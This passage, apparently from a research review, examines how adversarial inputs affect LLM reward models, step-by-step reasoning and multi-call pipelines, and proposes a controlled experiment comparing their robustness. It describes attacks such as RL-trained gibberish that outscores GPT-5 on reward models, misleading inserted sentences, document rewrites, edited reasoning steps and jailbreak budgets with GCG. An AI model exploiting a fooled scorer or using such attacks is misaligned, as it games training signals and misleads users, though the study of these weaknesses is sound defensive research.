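Reward models that give a single score to a whole response can fail just as badly. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) attacked models that developers use to rate chatbot replies. An attacking language model wrote each reply, and a fixed substitution turned it into nonsense by replacing every token with a different one. Using only the resulting scores, the attacker learned through reinforcement learning to produce nonsense that scored higher.

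The main target was a scorer at the top of a public ranking. It gave GPT-5's replies an average of 17.5 and the gibberish 43.8. Each of the 800 gibberish replies outscored GPT-5's reply to the same prompt. Random tokens averaged −3.4 and never outscored GPT-5's reply, so the scorer was not simply rewarding unfamiliar text. A person would spot the gibberish at once, and a filter for improbable text probably would too. But training that relied on the scorer alone could push a model towards producing such replies.

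Whole-response scorers also miss flaws in readable text. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared sound answers with flawed versions of about the same length, many of them on legal questions and reviewed by law students. Across 967 test pairs, eight scorers scored the sound answer higher between 67.5% and 84.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Larger scorers were not reliably better. When the flawed version left out necessary caveats, one scorer scored the sound answer higher only 21% of the time. A scorer like that would probably score "iron reduces tiredness" above "the trials show no clear benefit".

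Liu and colleagues partly repaired the scorers without retraining them. They compared the scorers' internal activations for sound and flawed answers, found the directions associated with being fooled, and removed them from the final calculation of the score. This raised the scorers' preference for sound answers by 21 percentage points on the kinds of flaw the repair targeted. An attacker who knew about the repair could look for other kinds of flaw.

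These results can't show which kind of scorer is easier to attack, because the tests differ in almost every respect.

| | Token search on process reward models | Gibberish attack on whole-response models |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Competition mathematics | General chat |
| What the attacker knows | The model's internals | Only the scores |
| What the attacker can change | Up to 100 added tokens | The whole reply, up to 2,048 tokens |
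| Training material for the attack | 8 solutions | 10,000 prompts |
| What counts as success | A higher average score for flawed solutions | A higher score than GPT-5's reply |

None of these studies attacked both kinds of scorer under matched conditions. The closest is still the comparison by Lightman and colleagues, which had both scorers choose from the same pools of solutions but included no attack.

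Developers can often supervise outcomes without a learned scorer, by having a program compare the final answer with a known one. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that this kind of reward is hard to exploit if the checker is trustworthy, whereas a process reward model can be biased and open to reward hacking because it is learned. DeepSeek's developers avoided learned scorers in reasoning tasks for much the same reason. Adding a process reward model in mathematics can therefore introduce a weakness that outcome training didn't have. Outcome supervision loses this advantage on a question like the one about iron supplements, where no program can check the answer and either kind of supervision needs a fallible judge.

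### Whether step supervision protects the trained model

When developers use step scores only in training, what matters is whether the training made the model itself harder to mislead.

An older experiment offers some evidence against this. In *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2022) studied systems in which one part selects sentences from a passage and a second part answers using only those sentences, so a person can read the intermediate step. The researchers trained some of these systems only on final answers and others also on sentences that people had marked as relevant evidence. They then inserted a misleading sentence that resembled the question but left the correct answer unchanged. For example, a passage supporting the claim that Jennifer Lopez was married gained a sentence saying that Jason Bourne was unmarried.

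The table gives scores before and after the attack on three tasks. In FEVER, the model judges whether a passage supports a claim, while in MultiRC and SQuAD it answers questions about a passage. The scores for FEVER and MultiRC are accuracy, and the score for SQuAD is how closely the words of the answer match the reference answer.

| Task | Reads the whole passage | Selects sentences, trained on answers | Selects sentences, also trained on marked evidence |
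|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 90.2 → 81.4 |
| MultiRC | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 68.7 → 63.7 |
| SQuAD | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 86.5 → 56.5 |

Supervising the selection made the drop larger on every task, from 5.2 to 8.8 points on FEVER, from 1.8 to 5.0 on MultiRC and from 20.6 to 30.0 on SQuAD. This is mainly because the supervised systems scored higher on ordinary passages. Under attack, the supervised and unsupervised systems scored almost the same (last two columns), so the attack removed nearly all the benefit of supervision.

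On MultiRC, the supervised system selected the misleading sentence 59% of the time, compared with 36% for the unsupervised one. The supervised system was easier to mislead because it had learned from human labels to select sentences that look like evidence, as the attacker's sentence did. The researchers then added random Wikipedia sentences to the training passages and trained the selector to leave them out. This raised the supervised system's accuracy on FEVER under attack from 81.4% to 86.1%, with almost no loss on ordinary passages. Labels on good steps were not enough on their own, but adding examples of what to reject helped, even though those examples looked nothing like the attack.

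Selecting sentences did not always help either. On hotel reviews, the attack reduced accuracy from 99.5% to 79.3% for the system that read the whole passage, and from 94.0% to 59.3% for the one that selected sentences first. In one test, the selector picked the attacker's adjective, "clean" or "dirty", 98.5% of the time, which left the second part of the system little other text to use.

These were small models from before the current generation, and in their steps they selected parts of the input instead of writing out reasoning. Every system also faced the same attacks. Chen and colleagues expected that stronger, gradient-based attacks would probably break all the systems.

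Newer work on step supervision has focused on whether the reasoning is sound. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced the learned scorer with a program. They first fine-tuned a model to write its reasoning in a fixed format so that software could extract claims, such as a chess player's chance of winning after a given move. The program checked each claim against a chess engine's analysis or another reliable source, and training rewarded correct claims as well as a good final move. Training that rewarded only the final move started from the same fine-tuned model.

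| Model and task | Accuracy, outcome-only → with checked steps | Answer agrees with the reasoning, outcome-only → with checked steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, chess | 53.4% → 53.6% | 72.1% → 97.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 8B, chess | 54.1% → 54.5% | 31.2% → 98.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 76.0% → 76.3% | 62.1% → 88.9% |

Using checked steps left accuracy almost unchanged but made the reasoning much more consistent with the answer. On GSM8K, the share of correct arithmetic claims also rose from 66% to 91%. Fluent wording or a string of connectives can't affect a program that recalculates a sum, so this method avoids the weaknesses of learned scorers. It works only for claims that a program can verify. A program could check the number of participants in a trial's table, for example, but not whether the trial is credible.

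The main experiments by Kim and colleagues include no hostile inputs, so they don't show whether this training makes a model harder to mislead, or easier because the model relies more on its steps. Researchers could test this by running attacks that others have already used on GSM8K, such as adding irrelevant numbers to the question or editing the steps, on both versions of the same model.

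## How to run a fair comparison

Most experiments so far have changed several things at once, such as the model and the number of calls. A cleaner experiment would change one thing at a time and need little more than an open model and a program that checks answers. It should first measure accuracy without an attacker, because splitting a task can lower accuracy so much that an attack can hardly lower it further.

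### What decomposition costs without an attack

*The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss of accuracy on 21 open models with 1 to 24 billion parameters. The models attempted 200 competition problems from MATH-500 and 200 problems from GSM-Hard, a harder version of GSM8K, using pipelines of three or four calls. In the *strict* pipeline, the first call reads the problem and each later call receives only the previous call's output. In the *re-grounded* pipeline, the later calls also receive the original problem. Both pipelines use the same model, instructions and output length limit, so the difference in accuracy is the accuracy lost by hiding the problem, which the paper calls the decomposition tax.

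In the worst case, Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters solved 79.5% of the MATH-500 problems with a single call, 55.5% in the re-grounded pipeline and 15.0% in the strict one. This result was extreme, but the four-call pipeline scored lower than a single call by a statistically clear margin for 17 of 20 models on MATH-500 and 16 of 20 on GSM-Hard. Wherever a single call beat the strict pipeline by more than 5 points, re-grounding recovered a median of 63% of the gap. The re-grounded pipelines still scored about 7 points below a single call on average.

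The loss comes from information that one call leaves out of its message to the next. In the four-call pipeline, the first call listed the numerical quantities and the question. That list might include the speeds of two trains and a one-hour delay but not which train left late. In a three-call pipeline, telling Gemma to keep the quantities and "every relationship stated between them" reduced its tax from 36.5 points to 7.0. Bu and colleagues also tried a placebo, in which the later calls received the problem with nearly all its words blanked out. The placebo recovered none of the loss, so a longer prompt does not explain the improvement.

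It also matters which call is shown the problem again. When the second interface was the one that lost information, showing the problem to the call after that interface helped more than showing it to the call before, for all seven models tested on both benchmarks. On MATH-500, showing it only to the earlier call was slightly worse than not showing it at all.

Most pipelines would probably lose less than 40 points, because the strict version withholds all outputs except the previous call's, and many real pipelines pass the earlier ones along. Both benchmarks are also mathematical. On the one other task that Bu and colleagues could measure cleanly, the loss was smaller in all four comparisons, but these involved only two models.

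Bu and colleagues ran no attacks, so they didn't test whether their repair weakens security. It probably does, because if the attacker's text is in the problem, re-grounding sends it to every call, whereas the strict pipeline sends it only to the first. An interface that loses the relationship between two numbers may also lose an attacker's irrelevant remark about cats. Showing the problem again only to the call after the lossy interface might be a reasonable compromise, since it exposes one more call instead of all of them.

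Re-grounding should have a different effect when the attack comes through a document. A designer can repeat the user's question in every call but not the document, which restores the lost context without exposing more calls to the hostile text. Re-grounding may even help if the attacker has altered a message between two calls, because the next call can compare that message with the original problem.

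A pipeline's loss of clean accuracy also limits what it can gain from being hard to attack, since robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy. Even if no attack worked on Gemma's strict pipeline, its robust accuracy would be 15.0%. An attack would have to break 81% of the problems the single call solves to lower its accuracy to that level, and 30% to lower it to the re-grounded pipeline's clean accuracy.

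### Five versions of one system

The experiment needs at least five *arms*, or versions of the system under test, all built on the same model.

| Arm | How it works | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | One call answers without written reasoning | The starting point |
| Chain of thought | One call writes out its steps first | Against direct answer: the effect of writing steps |
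| Strict pipeline | Several calls, each later one receiving only the previous output | Against chain of thought: the effect of splitting the task and withholding the problem |
| Re-grounded pipeline | The same calls, each also receiving the user's question | Against the strict pipeline: the effect of withholding the problem |
| Pipeline with a step scorer | The re-grounded pipeline, with a process reward model choosing among several candidates for each step | Against the re-grounded pipeline: the effect of judging steps |

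Every call should use the same model, because Wang and Mannby found that a weaker reader can cause failures that delegation alone does not. The model should also be good enough to solve most of the problems in a single call. Otherwise the tester learns mainly that the task was too hard.

The last comparison is fair only if the re-grounded pipeline also generates several candidates and picks one by majority vote. If it generates only one, the scored pipeline might do better just because it had more attempts.

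These arms still don't separate decomposition from step supervision completely, because the scorer appears only in a pipeline. Adding it to the chain-of-thought arm gives four combinations. Suppose that they had these robust accuracies:

| | No step scorer | Step scorer |
|---|---|---|
| One call with a chain of thought | 50% | 55% |
| Re-grounded pipeline | 52% | 65% |

The scored pipeline has a 15-point advantage over the plain chain of thought. Decomposition alone adds 2 points, and the scorer alone adds 5. The remaining 8 points appear only when the system has both, perhaps because a scorer judges short, separate steps more accurately. Someone who compared only the plain chain of thought with the scored pipeline might credit all 15 points to decomposition.

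To find out whether step supervision makes the model itself more resistant to attack, the tester can do as Kim and colleagues did and train two copies from the same starting point, rewarding one only for correct final answers and the other for correct steps as well. The tester then runs each copy both as a single call and as a pipeline, without a scorer. Training two copies takes more resources than adding a ready-made scorer, so it makes sense to do this test second.

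### Matching the computation

A pipeline usually does more computation than a single call, and Zaremba and colleagues found that more reasoning can make a model harder to attack. A pipeline might therefore seem more robust only because it generated more text.

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) shows how much the choice of baseline can matter for ordinary accuracy. Across 14 combinations of model and benchmark from an earlier study, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time and a debate among five agents 71.5%. A vote among five independent answers was right 74.7% of the time and used less computation than the debate. An audit of nine studies found 123 comparisons in which a multi-agent system beat a single answer and repeated sampling was also tested. In 53 of these, the advantage disappeared or reversed when repeated sampling was the baseline.

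Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists six resources: reasoning tokens, total tokens, money, time, independent samples and calls to outside tools. Two different designs will hardly ever use the same amount of all six, so the tester should decide which ones to match before seeing any results. The match doesn't always have to be exact. The tester can credit a pipeline with an advantage over a baseline only if the baseline used at least as much of the chosen resources. A baseline that used no more than the pipeline and did at least as well is enough to rule an advantage out.

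*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared single calls with several kinds of pipeline at the same reasoning-token limits, using questions that required combining several facts. The single call was best or statistically tied for best at every limit except the lowest, 100 tokens, which left too little room for useful reasoning.

Two systems with the same token limit can use different numbers of tokens. With a limit of 1,000, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged about 260 reasoning tokens in a single call and 530 in a sequential pipeline on one benchmark, though Tran and Kiela warn that their token counts for Gemini are approximate. The single call was still right more often (33% vs. 29%). In the proposed experiment, the chain-of-thought arm could answer repeatedly until it had used as many tokens as the pipeline, then take a vote. If the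 pipeline averages 2,400 tokens and one chain of thought averages 800, the chain-of-thought arm would vote over three answers.

Tran and Kiela also have some evidence in favour of pipelines. When they replaced 30% of the text the model read with random tokens, the single call did better, but at 70% the pipeline was clearly better. Perhaps splitting the work helped the model find the remaining useful information. This result is a reason to expect pipelines to do better under attack, but it doesn't demonstrate that they do, because an attacker would choose the replacements for their effect and Tran and Kiela ran this test on only one model.

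### Tasks and points of entry

Both sets of tasks should have answers that a program can check, which avoids the errors of automatic judges. One set could be mathematics problems, for which Bu and colleagues have measured the drawbacks of splitting. The other could resemble the iron-supplement question. For each question, the tester writes ten short reports of invented trials and fixes a rule that turns their results into "yes", "no" or "unclear". Because the trials are invented, no model can have memorised the answers. The right answer is always the one that the unaltered reports support.

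The attacker then enters at one point at a time.

| Point of entry | What the attacker may do | What receives the altered text |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Add up to 50 tokens that leave the correct answer unchanged | The single call; the first call of a strict pipeline; every call of a re-grounded one |
| Document | Rewrite one of the ten reports | The single call; one reading call in either pipeline |
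| Intermediate step | Replace one written step with a false one of the same length | The rest of the chain of thought; the next call in a pipeline |

The mathematics problems have no documents, so the second attack applies only to the invented trials. In the third attack, the tester should insert the same false claim at about the same stage of the solution in each arm. A wrong number in the first step of a chain of thought is not comparable to a wrong final result passed between the last two calls of a pipeline.

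A direct-answer model has no written step to replace, so its result for that attack should be "not applicable". Counting it as 100% robust would reward it for lacking the part under attack. The tester also shouldn't average the results from the three points of entry into one score. An average would treat attacks at each point as equally likely, when few attackers can edit a system's reasoning and anyone can publish a document.

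### Attacks fitted to each arm

Each arm needs its own attacks, developed with equal effort. One team, or several with similar skills, could spend 40 hours on each arm, using practice questions that don't appear in the final test. For the strict pipeline, they might look for wording that survives the first call's summary. For the scored pipeline, they would also look for false steps that the scorer rates highly. They would then stop changing the attacks and run them on the test questions.

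Evaluators should then run each arm's attacks on every other arm, and count a question as robust only if it survives all of them. Suppose the attacks designed for the pipeline break 10% of its questions, but those designed for the single call break 20% of the pipeline's questions. The attempt to adapt the attacks to the pipeline has evidently failed, and the results from those attacks are a poor measure of its real weaknesses.

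The budget during the final test should also be equal, and the unit used to measure it matters. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) counted the arithmetic operations that attacks needed to get harmful replies from ten models. Against one of them, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, a set of ready-made prompt templates reached a 50% success rate after about 23 trillion operations per request. Having another model rewrite the prompt took 39 trillion, and GCG took 400 trillion. If the budget were ten steps, all three attacks would count as using the same amount.

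A count of operations includes running the target, so a larger target looks harder to attack partly because each attempt takes more computation. A pipeline with many calls would get the same unfair advantage. The simplest solution is to report the success rate against both the number of attempts and the amount of computation, and to check whether the arms rank in the same order by both measures.

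The tester must also count successes in the same way for every arm. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe a published comparison in which one attack had 392 chances per request and the other had one. They also sent 160 requests, with no attack applied, to Llama 2, an older model from Meta, 50 times each at a setting that made its replies very random. An automatic judge marked at least one reply as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 attacks in an earlier study had scored 88% with about the same number of tries, though with a different judge.

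This is one more reason to run the unaltered question as often as the altered one.

### One set of results, two winners

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and each system always gives the same answer when asked the same question again. A single model's accuracy falls from 85% to 62% under attack, and a pipeline's falls from 70% to 60%.

The single model has higher robust accuracy, 62% to 60%, but it lost 23 of its 85 accuracy points (27%) under attack, while the pipeline lost 10 of its 70 (14%). A user who expects attacks and only wants correct answers has a slight reason to prefer the single model, while someone who wants to know which design is harder to disrupt might choose the pipeline.

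The second conclusion could easily be wrong, because the two systems answered different questions correctly before the attack. The attack may mostly have made the single model fail on difficult questions that the pipeline couldn't solve even without an attack. To check, the tester can look only at the questions that both systems solve without an attack. Suppose both systems solve 650 questions, only the single model solves another 200, and only the pipeline solves another 50. The table shows two ways the same totals could arise.

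| Questions | Solved without attack | Still solved, case A | Still solved, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Single model* | | | |
| Both systems solve | 650 | 580 | 460 |
| Only this system solves | 200 | 40 | 160 |
| Total | 850 | 620 | 620 |
| *Pipeline* | | | |
| Both systems solve | 650 | 555 | 560 |
| Only this system solves | 50 | 45 | 40 |
| Total | 700 | 600 | 600 |

In case A, the single model keeps 89% of the shared questions and the pipeline keeps 85%, so the single model is harder to attack on the questions where the two can be compared. Its larger overall loss came from the extra questions it had solved. In case B, the single model keeps only 71% of the shared questions and the pipeline keeps 86%, so the pipeline is harder to attack on those questions. The four headline percentages are the same in both cases.

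Comparing the systems only on questions both answer correctly excludes those the pipeline failed because the task was split, and it may leave few questions to compare. In Tran and Kiela's test of Gemini 2.5 Flash, both systems were right on 265 of 1,175 questions, only the single call was right on 124, and only the pipeline was right on 72.

Luck can also distort the selection when a system's answers vary between runs. If a system gets each of 100 questions right half of the time, about 50 will pass a single screening run, and about 25 of those will fail on the next run even if the attack does nothing. The less consistent system will therefore appear easier to attack. To avoid this, the tester can select the shared questions using one set of unaltered runs, then measure the attack's effect against a second set of unaltered runs.

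It's best to publish the result for every question, so that readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

### How many questions

Small differences require a lot of questions. For two arms with attack success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, tested on separate sets of questions, *Statistical primer* gives the number needed in each arm as

$$n = \frac{\left(z_{1-\alpha/2}\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + z_{1-\beta}\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1 - p_2)^2},$$

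where $\bar{p}$ is the average of the two rates. The usual choices are a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% chance of announcing a difference when there is none, and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size. They give $z_{1-\alpha/2} = 1.960$ and $z_{1-\beta} = 0.842$.

Distinguishing a 10% success rate from a 15% one takes about 686 questions per arm. Only about 200 are needed to distinguish 10% from 20%, but more than 1,500 are needed to distinguish 40% from 45%, because measured rates vary more by chance when the true rate is near 50%.

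Using the same questions for both arms can reduce these numbers. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing two models question by question, since they tend to find the same questions hard. The questions on which only one arm fails are the informative ones, as *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains. If these make up a share $d$ of the total, detecting a difference of $\delta$ takes about

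$$n = \frac{(1.960 + 0.842)^2\, d}{\delta^2}$$

questions. If the attack succeeds on 10% of questions in one arm and 15% in the other, with no tendency to hit the same ones, $d$ is 22% and the saving disappears, since $n$ is about 690. If it often hits the same questions and $d$ is only 10%, about 314 are enough. The tester can estimate $d$ from a small trial run. Bu and colleagues used 200 questions per test with this kind of pairing, and could typically detect differences of about 5.5 points or more. That was plenty for a 40-point loss but wouldn't reliably separate 10% from 15%.

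These are numbers of usable questions. If the tester counts only questions that both systems solve, and these make up 65% of the test as in the worked example, the tester needs about 1,060 questions to get 686 usable ones. At the overlap that Tran and Kiela found, the tester would need about 3,000.

Five altered versions of one question don't count as five independent questions either, because a system that fails on one version will probably fail on others. In Miller's example, a benchmark repeats each question in several languages. Treating every translation as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points, while grouping translations of the same question gave 1.62. Reducing the grouped error to 0.86 would take about 3.5 times as many groups of questions.

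Repeating each question makes the estimate of average accuracy more precise. Miller calculates that, if difficulty is spread evenly across questions, answering each one twice reduces the variance of the average by a third and answering four times halves it. Repeats can never reduce it by more than two-thirds, so adding new questions soon becomes more useful. Miller also advises against lowering a model's randomness just to get steadier scores, because this can change the behaviour under test.

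Testing whether decomposition and step supervision reinforce each other requires four arms instead of two, and roughly twice as many questions per arm to detect an effect of the same size.

The five arms and three points of entry give 26 applicable comparisons between pairs of arms. If all the arms were equally robust, one or two comparisons would still look significant by chance. The tester should therefore name the main comparison in advance, for example the chain of thought against the re-grounded pipeline when the attack comes through a document. Bu and colleagues show why it helps to commit to predictions early. They registered a rule for predicting which call in a pipeline would benefit from seeing the problem, tested it on two new pipelines, and rejected it.

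With 700 questions for each point of entry and 50 attempts per question, the attacks would take up to 490,000 answers, many of them involving several model calls. The unaltered runs would add a few hundred thousand more. That should be affordable with a small open model, especially if the tester stops attacking a question once an attempt succeeds, but it could be very expensive with a large commercial model.

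### What each result would mean

Each row assumes that the arms used comparable amounts of computation and that the difference is larger than chance would explain.

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The chain of thought beats direct answers, but neither pipeline beats the chain of thought | Writing out steps helps. Splitting them between calls adds nothing. |
| Both pipelines beat a single chain of thought, but not a vote among several | The advantage came from extra computation, which a single model could use just as well. |
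| The strict pipeline loses fewer shared questions than the re-grounded one when the attack is in the question | Withholding the problem protects the later calls, so the repair for lost accuracy has a security cost. |
| The two pipelines lose equally few shared questions in that test | Re-grounding is safe against the attacks tried, and the worry about exposing every call was probably mistaken. |
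| A pipeline wins when the attack is in a document but loses when the attacker edits a step | Neither design is more robust in general. The choice depends on what attackers can reach. |
| The scorer helps the single call as much as it helps the pipeline | Judging steps is useful with or without decomposition. |
| The scorer helps until the attacks target it, and then makes things worse | The scorer has become the easiest part of the system to attack. |
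| The pipeline loses fewer shared questions but has lower robust accuracy | Splitting the task makes attacks harder, but costs more correct answers than it saves. |
| Attacks almost never succeed on any arm | The attacks were too weak to rank the arms, or the model resists them in every arrangement. Stronger attacks are needed to tell which. |
| The order of the arms changes as the attack budget grows | There is no single winner. The tester should report which arm does better at each budget. |
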